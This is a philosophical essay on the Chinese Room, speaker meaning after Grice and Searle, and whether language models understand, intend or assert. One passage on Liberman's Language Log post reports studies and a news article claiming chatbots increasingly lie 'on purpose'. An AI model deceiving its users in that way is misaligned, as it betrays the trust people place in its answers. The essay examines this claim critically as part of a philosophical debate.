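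The spy could react if she chose to, but a person with locked-in syndrome can hear and follow speech while being able to move little except the eyes. The condition usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. Such a patient may understand that the building is on fire, believe it, know what follows and badly want to leave. Of the four things a hearer normally does, only the last, acting on what was said, is missing. Relatives may not realise that the patient is conscious until somebody notices that the blinks are deliberate.

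Hilary Putnam described a more extreme case in *Brains and Behavior* (1963), which argues against the view that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. He imagined "super-spartans", whose adults have learned to suppress every wince and scream. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but they mention it only in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist can still point to what they say, so Putnam also imagined people who never mention pain and pretend not to know what the word means. He compared pain with a disease such as polio. Both words refer to the cause of the symptoms, and a person can have the cause without the symptoms.

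A behaviourist can reply that the spy would leave the building if she stopped caring about being caught. That is true, but it explains her behaviour by what she wants and what she believes about the officer. Those are also mental states, and anyone who tries to define them by behaviour will need to refer to other mental states.

Putnam's example applies only partly to language. One person can easily hide that she understands Chinese, but a whole people who understood a language and never spoke, wrote or responded to it could not teach it to their children, and it is unclear what would make it theirs. This difficulty doesn't arise for the super-spartans, because pain doesn't need to be taught. The cases of the spy and the patient are therefore better evidence about understanding, though they show only that individuals can have it without the usual behaviour.

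Searle blamed much of the confusion about thinking machines on a "residual behaviorism" among researchers, who are tempted to credit a machine with the same mental states as people when it produces the same outputs. The examples of the spy and the patient support him against behaviourists but not against functionalists, who can say that both people have a state that normally leads to leaving a burning building, and that some other cause is blocking its effect.

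### Searle inside the robot

If the man's problem is that his Chinese symbols have no connection with fires and staircases, an engineer might try to supply one by putting the computer inside a robot. This is the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale. The robot would have a television camera for eyes, and arms and legs for walking about, hammering nails, eating and drinking. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or tasted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reply as the idea that a robot could learn the meanings of words as a child does, by seeing and doing. If such a robot read the note, it would go down the stairs.

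Searle first responded that the reply gives up strong AI, because if understanding needs causal relations with the outside world, it isn't solely a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out operate the motors, but nobody has told him so. In the encyclopedia's version, the camera's signals arrive as strings of digits on a ticker tape in the corner, and the man treats them as more symbols to look up.

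When the fire starts, the tape runs, the note arrives and the man follows his rules. The robot walks down four flights of stairs and out into the street with him inside. He does not know that there was a fire or that he has gone anywhere. In Searle's words, he doesn't "see what comes into the robot's eyes" and "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". Searle thought that the man was the only thing in the robot with intentionality. If so, nobody intends to leave the building, and the robot is just moving about as a result of its wiring and program.

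This depends on a distinction between acting and moving. Wittgenstein asked in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Searle answered in *Intentionality* (1983) that an intention is left over. He cited patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who made their hands move by stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode. The patients told Penfield that he had done it and they had not. For Searle, the robot's legs likewise move without the robot intending it. A sprinkler system also responds suitably to a fire, but he would not credit it with a belief. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not.

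Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, replied to Searle in 1980. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough to give a machine beliefs. But he thought a machine could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to the world, and that connections passing through a little man in the head are not the right ones. Fodor is right that Searle committed a fallacy by showing that one link fails and concluding that every link would. His own position also has a large gap, because he admitted that nobody knows what the right connections are. Without knowing that, it is hard to see why the man should spoil them if he passes on every signal correctly, as a wire would.

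In 1991 Fodor changed his view, arguing that the man in the room isn't running the program because, in a genuine run, each symbol must directly cause its effect, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of "all the zillions of criticisms" he had received. He took Fodor to be claiming that a man who tries to carry out the steps of a program thereby fails to carry them out.

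A thought experiment in the encyclopedia raises a problem for both Searle and Fodor. One of a patient's neurons fails, and surgeons install an artificial one beside it, which Searle controls by radio from his room. When a light shows that the neighbouring cells have fired, he works some switches according to a program. The artificial neuron then releases its chemicals just as the old one did, and the patient goes on talking as before. Few people will say that she has stopped understanding English because a man relays the signals of one cell, so Fodor cannot object simply because a man is part of the causal chain. Nor does Searle's ignorance of what she is thinking show that she isn't thinking it, and his ignorance inside the robot doesn't show that the robot isn't thinking either. Searle then takes over more and more of her neurons as they fail, and if her understanding disappears at some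 point, he needs to say when and why.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, questioned whether programs are pure syntax. A running program makes a machine do things, and she thought this gave the program a causal "toehold in semantics". John Haugeland similarly held that a processor executing a program responds to its instructions as meaningful. This kind of meaning suits orders better than reports. A machine that lifts its leg on receiving a certain code has, in a thin sense, treated the code as an order to do so. "The building is on fire" is a report, and no single movement counts as carrying it out. What a hearer should do about it depends on where she is and what she wants. Boden's argument could at most explain how a robot's internal codes are about its own movements. To explain how one of its symbols could be about fire, she would still need something like Fodor's connections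 with the world.

Boden also extended the systems reply to the robot. She argued that people, not their brains, see bean sprouts and understand English, so nobody should expect Searle to understand anything when he takes the place of the robot's brain. Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, develops the point with questions like those he put to the room. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might answer "My old friend Shakey". If someone telephoned Searle inside it and asked him the same question in English, he might complain about his four walls and his endless notebooks. If the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle innocently followed his rules, nobody should charge him with murder, because he is not the agent of what it does. By the same reasoning, he deserves no credit for the escape down the stairs.

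This seems right about Searle, and it means he cannot infer from his not intending to leave that nobody intended to. But it leaves open whether the robot is an agent, since a machine can do damage that nobody intended, as when a lorry's brakes fail on a hill and it wrecks a street.

Tim Crane supposed instead that the man begins to act in the world of Chinese people. Crane thought the man would soon realise what the symbols mean, and he probably would. If he saw a crowd run for the exit two or three times when the same character appeared on a screen, he would start running too. But he learns with a human brain and already knows about fires, so his success is no evidence that a computer would learn the same thing. Crane himself concluded only that meaning might begin to arise once the outside world affects the room, and he accepted that thinking could not then be just manipulating symbols.

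### An inner state or an ability

Searle and most of these critics think of understanding as something inside a person that causes behaviour and shows in it. Searle thinks it must have the causal powers of a brain, while functionalists think it must have the right causal role. On either view, the patient has this inner state but cannot act on it, and the man at the desk lacks it.

Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to picture understanding as something going on in the mind. Moyal Sharrock quotes a lecture in which he suggests taking understanding a word to mean, roughly, being able to use it, because people are less inclined to picture an ability that way. In the *Investigations* he describes a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one, and asks whether someone who acts on the call in this way doesn't understand it. He also considers a pupil who is learning to continue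 a series of numbers and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. The pupil may have thought of a formula or felt relieved. But he could have done either and still got the next number wrong, so understanding the series can't consist in either.

Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, explain that for Wittgenstein the tests of understanding lie in behaviour, and any inner process scientists might discover in the mind or brain is irrelevant to what understanding is. They develop one of his arguments into an objection to cognitive science. Suppose someone understands a spoken word by translating it into an internal representation. How does she understand the representation? If she has to translate it too, the same question arises again. If she can understand it without translating it, she might as well have understood the word that way.

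Proudfoot and Copeland show why Wittgenstein would deny that the ability account makes the man in the room a competent speaker of Chinese, even though the man can answer questions in it. Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. Two people might respond to a request for five red apples in the same way, by going to the right drawer, matching the colour against a chart and counting, yet only one of them might understand the request. To follow a rule, a person must take part in a custom, in a society of people who follow rules. She must have learned from others correcting her, and she must make her own judgements about what is correct.

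The man in the room can do all this with his English rules but not with Chinese. He can't explain the character for fire to a child, notice that somebody has used it wrongly, or use it to get anyone out of the building. According to Rapaport, Proudfoot considers a speaker who asks "Are you in pain?" in Chinese without knowing the language, and calls this a paradigm case of talking without thinking. She and Searle therefore agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but on her approach the evidence is what he cannot do with it, so there is no need to ask what is inside him. *Output*, a Times Higher Education review of the same collection, reports that she asks whether anyone should even care if a machine understands, as long as it functions adequately. What counts as adequate depends on the function, since the man can answer letters in Chinese but could not act as a fire warden.

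The two approaches differ more over the robot that walks out of the building. For Searle, whether it understands depends on what it is made of and how it works. On the ability account, it depends on what the robot can do and how it came to be able to do it. According to the abstract of Proudfoot's *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), Wittgenstein was the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. Fred Dretske reached a similar view by a different argument. He held that states get their content through natural selection or learning, so an exact copy of a person, created by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no beliefs. A robot that left the factory with its program complete might then fail to understand the warning, while one that had learned Chinese among people who corrected it would at least have a chance of understanding it.

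Wittgenstein himself, however, thought that machines do not resemble human beings in any of the ways that matter, according to Proudfoot and Copeland. He remarked that a smiling mouth smiles only in a human face. Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, discusses the "face robots" that engineers build to interact with people through expressions and gestures. Whether a robot's rubber mouth is smiling is the same kind of question as whether the robot that went down the stairs was escaping. To answer either, Wittgenstein would consider the life around the movement, while Searle would consider the mechanism that produces it.

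### When the ability is blocked

The spy example does not count against the ability account, because people keep abilities while they are not using them, as a swimmer keeps the ability to swim while she is asleep.

Locked-in patients are a harder case, since they really have lost the ability to leave the building or to shout. But they can still be frightened by the sentence, notice that it contradicts what the nurse said, wonder about the lift, and answer questions by blinking in code. If this counts as using a sentence, they still have the ability to use it. Most of this use is invisible, however, which makes the account somewhat less appealing, because it was supposed to replace hidden inner activity with something observable.

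A defender could say instead that patients understand the warning because they *would* leave if their muscles worked. The man at the desk has working muscles and stays. So some present difference between him and the patients, presumably in their brains, must explain why they would go and he would not. A supporter of the inner-state view will say that this difference is the understanding, while a Wittgensteinian will say that it only makes the understanding possible, just as alcohol gives a drink the power to intoxicate but is not itself that power. The disagreement affects who counts as understanding, so it is not merely verbal. If a robot had all the same abilities on an entirely different basis, Searle would have a reason to count that basis against it, but the Wittgensteinian would not.

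The most difficult case is a child who has been almost completely paralysed since birth. At ten she gets a device she can operate with her eyes, and it turns out she has been following her family's conversations for years. It would be perverse to say that she began to understand them on the day the device arrived. Yet she has never fetched a slab, and nobody has ever corrected her use of a word. A Wittgensteinian can answer that she grew up among people who did these things and learned by watching, and Gilbert Ryle's idea that spectators and performers draw on the same know-how might help. This answer preserves the ability account, but only in a version that doesn't require past performance. It is also hard to maintain that what goes on inside her is irrelevant, because before the device arrived, it was all that distinguished her from a child who understood nothing.

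### Searle's Background

Searle was closer to Wittgenstein than the Chinese Room suggests. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he considered a customer who orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and is served one encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic. The customer has not received what he ordered, although he said nothing about plastic and had never thought about it. Adding "and not in plastic" would not solve the problem, because there are endless other ways to get the order wrong.

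In *Intentionality*, Searle concluded that people can understand sentences only if they have what he called the Background, a set of capacities, habits and know-how that do not themselves represent anything. All human beings share some of it, such as being able to walk, grasp things and recognise them. Some belongs to a particular culture, such as knowing what to do with a door or a bottle of beer. He argued for the Background with a regress much like Wittgenstein's. At some point a person must simply know how to go on, because if she needed a further rule or belief to apply each thing she understood, she would need another to apply that one, and she could never start.

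Searle's example was learning to ski. A beginner follows explicit instructions about leaning forward and keeping the weight on the downhill ski. Searle thought that practice makes these instructions irrelevant, because it gives the skier's body a skill that works without them. He rejected the view that an expert has memorised the instructions so well that she follows them unconsciously. He later wrote, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), that much of Wittgenstein's late work is about what Searle called the Background.

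Searle still disagreed strongly with Wittgenstein about where the abilities that make up the Background are located. He held that the Background exists in people's brains and bodies, and that someone who was really a brain in a vat could have all of it. Customs and training may produce it, but a person does not need them to have it now. Searle thought that beliefs and intentions need the Background in order to work, but it does not replace inner states with content, and the man in the room still lacks any belief about what the note says.

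But the man has almost all the Background he needs. He knows how to deal with fires, stairs and hamburgers, and lacks only the connection between that know-how and the Chinese characters. If someone translated a fire warning for him, he would run. Translation would not help a computer that merely answered questions, because it would not know how to deal with fires in any language. In this respect the thought experiment makes the computer look closer to understanding than Searle's own theory implies.

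The Background also gives Searle's critics an argument. If practice builds expertise into a nervous system without storing any rules, then training an artificial network through practice seems to be an attempt at something similar. Andy Clark agreed with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong to conclude the same about networks, which have the flexible inner structure that programs like Schank's lack. Searle answered that a computer simulating such a network is still running a program, and he would have to say the same of a simulated skier, however well it skied.

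## Speakers' intentions and whether the room means anything

The operator's answer about the burnt hamburger is a correct Chinese sentence, and anyone outside who reads it will learn that the man left his food. This does not necessarily mean that anybody has told them so, because telling is something a speaker does on purpose. So besides asking whether anything in the room understands Chinese, we can ask whether anyone there means anything by the answer.

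### What a speaker has to intend

The word "mean" covers two different relations. In *Meaning*, the British philosopher Paul Grice (1957) compared spots that mean measles with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles, but the rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice said that the spots have natural meaning and the rings have non-natural meaning, and he set out to explain the non-natural kind.

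Grice argued that a sign does not mean something just because it regularly causes people to believe it. People who see a man putting on a tail coat conclude that he is going to a dance, and they are often right, but he has not told them anything by getting dressed. Likewise, the room's answers regularly give Chinese readers true beliefs about hamburgers, but that alone does not show that the room means anything by them.

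Grice based his account of meaning on the speaker's intentions. His first condition is that the speaker must intend to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief. This is not enough, because someone could leave B's handkerchief at a murder scene intending the detective to believe that B did it, without meaning by the handkerchief that B did it.

Grice therefore added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise this intention. That rules out the handkerchief, because the plan fails if the detective realises that someone planted it. But Herod still meets the condition when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he also intends her to recognise this intention. A child who feels faint and lets her mother see how pale she is may have intentions of the same kind. Grice described such cases as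 "deliberately and openly letting someone know", which he held is still not telling.

Salome only has to look at the dish, so its effect on her doesn't depend on her recognising what Herod intends. Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph will make Mr X suspicious whatever he thinks of the person who shows it to him, and would have done so even if he had found it lying in his room. The drawing will persuade him of very little unless he realises that the person who drew it is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. So Grice's last condition, which the drawing meets and the photograph does not, is that the speaker intends the effect to come about partly because the hearer recognises the speaker's intention.

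A hotel receptionist who tells a guest that breakfast is at seven meets all three conditions. She intends him to believe it, she intends him to see that she intends this, and she expects him to believe it partly because he sees it. Grice insisted that recognising the speaker's intention must give the hearer a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a signal to blush, the grunt would still mean nothing, because he cannot control his blushing. The intended effect of an order is an action. A policeman means something by waving at a car to stop it, but not by standing in its way.

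Grice hoped to explain the standing meaning of words in the same terms, roughly as what people in general intend to achieve by using them. He did not think that speakers consciously plan every remark, and he disclaimed any wish to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Pointing out that a machine never deliberates about what to say is therefore not enough to refute the claim that it means something.

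### The captured soldier

Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, thought that Grice had captured something essential to speaking a language but had neglected what the words themselves mean. His counterexample is an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. He wants them to believe that he is a German officer so that they will release him, but he doesn't know enough German or Italian to say so. The only German he knows is a line of poetry from school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" ("Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"). He recites it to his captors, trusting that they don't know enough German to see through him.

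The soldier seems to meet Grice's conditions. He intends the Italians to believe that he is a German officer, he intends them to recognise this intention, and he relies on their recognising it. But the sound of German alone might convince them, as a uniform would, which would make the case more like the photograph. Searle deals with this by supposing that the soldier wants them to think he is *telling* them he is an officer.

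On Grice's account, the soldier means by his line of poetry that he is a German officer. Searle found this plainly false. The soldier wants his Italian captors to think that he means it, but that is part of the deception, which depends on misleading them about what the German words mean. Searle concluded that meaning depends on convention as well as intention. A speaker who uses words literally intends to produce an effect in the hearer, and intends the hearer to recognise this intention through the rules that connect the words with that effect. The German for "I am a German officer" would have worked like this, but the soldier's plan works only if the Italians do not know the rules.

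The correction applies to literal speech, so it does not rule out irony. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour can mean that the weather is foul, because she expects her hearer to know what the words ordinarily mean and to work out why she chose them. The soldier, however, needs hearers who don't know what his words ordinarily mean and so can't work out why he chose them.

Grice could make a smaller change. The Open University's *Searle's objection*, part of a course on language and thought, suggests that he could require the speaker's intention to fit what the speaker *believes* the words mean. The soldier does not believe a line about lemon trees means he is an officer, so he would not mean this by it. What he means would still depend only on his own state of mind. The course also offers a version in which the intention has to fit what the speaker thinks his audience takes the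 words to mean. That version seems to bring the problem back, since the soldier hopes the Italians will take the line to mean he is an officer.

Suppose an incompetent instructor has taught the soldier that the line means "I am a German officer". Under Searle's rule he still does not mean that he is an officer, but under the weaker rule he does. The Open University reports that people's intuitions about this case differ. The most natural description is probably that the soldier means he is an officer, although his words do not mean that. If so, the weaker rule is right about what speakers mean, and Searle is right that the meaning of the sentence does not depend on the speaker.

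### The soldier and the operator

The soldier and the operator both produce foreign words without regard to their meaning. The soldier's plan would be the same if he had forgotten what the poem was about. But he wants the Italians to believe something and chooses his sounds for that purpose, while the operator only follows his rules and has no aim towards anyone outside the room.

By Grice's standard, the operator means nothing by what he writes, because he does not intend it to have any effect on his readers, and so there is no such intention for them to recognise. The Chinese sentence he hands out is still meaningful. If Grice is right about where the meaning of words comes from, the sentence gets its meaning from Chinese speakers, who use such sentences to tell each other things.

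So a speaker's intention and the meaning of his words do not determine each other. The soldier wants his audience to believe something, but that does not make his words mean it. Likewise, the operator's words mean that a man did not eat his hamburger, but the operator does not mean this just because his words do.

A tourist with a phrasebook knows no more Chinese than the operator, but her book gives an English translation beside each line of characters, so she can ask for the railway station by pointing to the right line. The operator has, in effect, a vast phrasebook without the English column. Restoring that column would let him mean things by the Chinese, but only by giving him the semantics that Searle says no program contains. Merely telling him that people outside read his answers would not be enough. He might then hope to please or mislead them, but like the soldier, he would be using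 words that did not express his aim.

If the operator does not mean that the man left his hamburger, perhaps someone else does. It could be the separate Chinese-speaking mind that Cole thinks the program might create or, less mysteriously, the people who wrote the program.

### What the programmers meant

When a train plays a recorded warning that the doors are closing, the meaning comes from the railway staff who recorded it, and nobody supposes that the loudspeaker means anything. The staff mean the warning even if they are asleep when it plays. A defender of the room could say that its answers express the programmers' intentions in the same way.

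Searle accepts this. He wrote in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers appear to have exists "solely in the minds" of those who program and use them. In his later vocabulary, the answers have derived intentionality. This concession does not weaken his argument, because supporters of strong AI claim that the computer itself understands, and the programmers' understanding cannot make that true.

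It is less clear how much the programmers' intentions cover. Grice had a similar difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by it. He still thought the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions. A general intention is enough here, since officials wanted drivers to stop whenever the light turned red. Schank's group likewise wanted their program to answer questions about restaurants correctly.

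Such general intentions account for much less of what a large language model produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Schank's group built their program and its database by hand, so its few sentences about restaurants could rarely surprise them, whereas a language model can generate many paragraphs that its programmers did not expect. If a model invents a court case, nobody at the company intended anyone to believe in that case. No programmer meant the sentence describing it, but the sentence still has a meaning, which comes from how people use English.

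A company may still be liable for such words. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. He took his claim to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling is sensible about liability, but it does not show that anyone at Air Canada meant what the customer read.

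Some philosophers also doubt that machines get all their intentionality from people. A photograph of Turing is a photograph of Turing even if someone who looks at it takes him for somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when a robot generates the sentence "I am now in the clock-room", the sentence is about that robot because of what caused it, and a reader who thinks it is about another robot is mistaken. This is a reasonable objection to the view that only an interpreter can make a machine's sentence be about something, but it does not yet show that the robot means anything by the sentence. Grice denied that a person means anything by showing someone a photograph, and a sentence can likewise be about the clock-room because of its causes without anyone meaning anything by it.

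### Motives and giving a damn

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, in their 1980 commentary on Searle's article, agreed with him that the program he described did not understand, but disagreed about what it lacked. They thought he had failed to distinguish form from function. When a person reads a sentence, it may change her memories, her plans, or what she likes and dislikes. A process with the same form that affects nothing else does not have the same function. They thought that a computer could also run the rest of a mental system, including motives of its own, and that a program that was part of such a system could understand.

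John Haugeland had put the point more bluntly the year before, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went on to argue that genuine intelligence and semantics require a capacity for commitment in how one lives, which amounts to love.

The appeal to motives fits well with Grice, because a speaker who intends an effect has to want something. Unlike the robot reply, it need not require giving up strong AI. If having motives is a matter of how a program is organised, the right program would supply them. Georges Rey has sketched what he calls a "modest mind", a computational system that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and how it represents the world, and translates between a natural language and its own internal code. Such a system might produce the Chinese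 for "The building is on fire" because its goal is for people to leave and it represents them as not knowing about the fire. Rey argues that anyone explaining its behaviour would have to attribute to it the same states they would attribute to an ordinary Chinese speaker.

Searle could treat the goals as he treated the robot's camera, as more symbols for the man in the room to handle. One sheet of paper would carry a string that the engineers call a goal, and the man would follow rules for choosing outputs that brought another string closer to matching it. He would not know that the goal was to empty a burning building, or care whether that happened. Searle also thought it a general mistake to confuse a simulation with the thing itself. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he saw no reason to treat simulated love or pain differently.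 The same argument would apply to a simulated wish.

The man's indifference proves little, since the goals were never supposed to be his. The comparison with fires is a better argument, but simulating some activities amounts to doing them. Someone checkmated by a program has lost a real game of chess, although no pieces moved outside the computer. Searle and his critics disagree about whether wanting is more like burning or more like playing chess, so the comparison with fires does not settle the matter.

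Haugeland's remark is too strong if it means that a speaker must care about what she is saying. A station announcer who says that the 8.15 leaves from platform four means it, even if she doesn't care whether anyone catches the train. But she does care about other things, such as her wages and getting home. A chess program may have checkmate as its only goal, and if a programmer replaced that with the goal of losing quickly, nothing in the program would resist or regret the change. This makes it doubtful that having a goal in the engineer's sense is the same as having a concern of one's own.

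Tom Ziemke argues that a robot with layered systems for regulating its own body might have a basis for emotion and meaning. Such a robot would at least have something to lose. But Searle would ask whether the regulation did more than pass further symbols to a program, and neither Ziemke's proposal nor Rey's contains an answer he would have had to accept.

Sloman defended strong AI more directly in a later paper, *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* He claimed that even computers without AI programs show a significant part of what makes up human understanding, and that arguing about whether machines *really* understand is only arguing about definitions, although an ethical question remains. The second claim seems too quick when applied to speech. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has told him something or merely printed a sentence is also asking whether there is anyone there to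 trust or blame, and a definition will not settle that.

### Dennett's predictions

The appeals to programmers and to motives do not challenge Searle's idea of original intentionality, but Dennett rejects it. In his view, attributing beliefs and intentions, whether to people or to machines, is a way of predicting behaviour, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". A player who says that a chess computer wants to get its queen out early may predict its next moves quite well, although she could never work them out from its circuits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that such attributions never describe intrinsic properties, even when people make them about themselves.

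In his best-known argument, Dennett imagines a man who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century. The man has himself put into hibernation and leaves his capsule in the care of a robot, which must find energy and avoid danger. He can't foresee what it will meet, so he designs it to make its own plans. All the robot's purposes come from the man's wish to be safe, so Searle would call them derived. Dennett replies that natural selection shaped people as machines for preserving their genes, so if the robot's purposes are derived, human purposes are too.

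If Dennett is right, whether the room means anything depends only on whether people can predict its output well by treating it as a speaker. They can, since a reader of Chinese who assumes the room is trying to give her a correct answer will seldom be surprised.

Searle thought that the difference between things with minds and things without them had to lie in the things themselves. If it depended only on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He agreed that people credit apes and dogs with intentionality partly because they cannot otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, but he thought they also do so because the animals have eyes, noses and skin and are evidently made of similar stuff to people. As with the lifelike robot, he would stop relying on successful prediction once he knew that a program produced the behaviour. He can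 also answer the story about the hibernating man by pointing out that natural selection has no intentions, so people cannot have derived theirs from it the way a shopping list derives its meaning from the shopper.

Dennett's view also risks a regress, because only a creature with a mind can attribute an intention. If Anna has intentions only because Ben finds it useful to attribute them to her, then Ben must have a mind only because someone else finds it useful to attribute one to him, and so on without end. Dennett answered such worries in *Real Patterns* (1991) by arguing that the patterns in behaviour that make the predictions work exist whether or not anyone notices them. This stops the regress but brings him closer to Searle, since having an intention is then a fact about the thing that has it. They still disagree about whether that fact concerns the pattern in its behaviour or what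 produces the pattern. Block's table of recorded conversations is a difficult case for Dennett, because for an hour it would show the pattern of a sensible speaker although nothing in it worked out what to say.

Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that no program can give rise to meaning with the claim that no program can give rise to *consciousness* of meaning. The charge has some force against the thought experiment, since the operator can report only what he is conscious of. It has less force when applied to Grice's conditions, because the operator has no intention, conscious or unconscious, of informing anyone.

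### Whether language models assert anything

*AI deception?*, a June 2024 Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, criticised a news article and the two studies behind it for crediting chatbots with communicative intentions without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. The article had reported that models were getting better at lying "on purpose". Liberman pointed out that people had been writing programs to play poker and bridge for decades without anyone describing them in such human terms, although the games involve bluffing. He said there was more to consider than how the programs behave, but did not claim that the newer descriptions were wrong.

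Much of the debate since then has been about assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make an unusually bold case for language models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion, and defend these as literally true. They then argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention, and conclude that sophisticated models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. When critics object that models lack a body or motives of their own, Cappelen and Dever reply that models either have these things or don't need them to be agents.

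Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, so they don't have to settle first what minds are made of. But their argument depends heavily on taking those descriptions literally. People also say that a cash machine refused their card, and few conclude that it has intentions. The Chinese readers outside Searle's room would say that the room answered their question, and Searle would reject that description before any question of knowledge or belief came up. Cappelen and Dever argue against treating such descriptions as loose talk, but a reader who shares Searle's view of the room will want a reason to take them literally that does not apply equally to the operator's output.

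In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin is more cautious. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the models as mere parrots, since they can perform many tasks well. But he distinguishes competence at a task from agency, and he warns against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. He describes the models as simulators of discourse.

Lin's account of how the models work also raises a problem about what a model could intend. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a separate procedure then selects one. Depending on that procedure, the same model may answer yes to a question one time and no another. If Grice asked which answer the model intended its reader to believe, there might be only the probabilities to cite. People change their minds too, but they can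 usually say which answer they stand by.

The problem is less severe for some systems that developers build around a model. Lin explains that a system can treat the model's output as an action, such as a database query, and feed the result into the next prompt, and that this loop can function as a controller that makes decisions. For example, a system might email a customer about an unpaid bill, check whether the money has arrived and try different wording if it has not. Such a system has at least the outward form of a speaker with an aim towards an audience, which Searle's operator never had.

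In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue on different grounds that language models do not make assertions. They treat assertion as a social practice with norms, which requires that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are and that the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. A model also trained to be correct may meet the first but still fails the second. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use a model to make assertions by proxy, which fits the Air Canada case, where the airline bore the penalty.

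Developers retrain models that give wrong answers, but that seems more like recalibrating a thermometer than reproaching a liar. The requirement may look too strict for people, since a dying man with no reputation to lose can still assert that the money is under the floorboards. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he belongs to a practice in which others have held him to his word all his life. A chatbot's position is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of one that says, "Here's the answer to your question, but I don't understand your question." A person who said this would be taking back the assertion while making it, but a chatbot's user may simply use the answer.

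That user's reasons for believing the answer also matter on Grice's account. Suppose he asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. If he believes the reply because he thinks the chatbot is trying to inform him, he is treating it as a speaker. If he believes it because the chatbot's cooking times have usually been right, he is treating it as a gauge, from which he can learn the cooking time without supposing that anyone has told him. He would then still believe the reply if he discovered that nobody intended him to, just as Mr X would still be suspicious if he had found the photograph by accident.

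## Deception by the room and of the room

If a chatbot gives the wrong time for boiling an egg, a user who treats it as a gauge will form a false belief, but he has no more reason to say it lied than if his kitchen timer ran slow. Lying takes more than causing a false belief, and philosophers disagree about how much more. Their disagreements bear on the Chinese Room because people outside it also form a belief that Searle thinks is false, that somebody inside understands their Chinese.

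### Lying, misleading and deceiving

On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies if she makes a statement to someone, believing it is false and intending him to believe it is true. She does not have to succeed, and the statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he says Gris is in the cemetery. By bad luck Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. Philosophers who think a lie must be false would have to say he only tried to lie.

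A bigger dispute is whether a liar must intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an examination and denies it to a dean. The student knows that the dean doesn't believe him, but also that the dean never punishes anyone who has not confessed. Carson counts the denial as a lie because the student implicitly guarantees that it is true. Critics answer that nobody can guarantee something to a person who already knows it is false, or that the student does intend to deceive. In *Lying and Deception*, Don Fallis suggests that the traditional definition may still capture the kind of lie that philosophers mainly care about, even if it leaves out cases like this one. The dispute makes little difference to the Chinese Room, because people outside do form the belief in question.

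A person can also mislead someone without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call a true statement made to mislead a palter.

Deceiving differs from lying in two ways. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief. Ibbieta, for example, lied to the guards but did not deceive them about where Gris was. People can also deceive without making a statement. Kant gives the example of a man who deceives a thief, in order to catch him, by packing a bag as though leaving on a journey.

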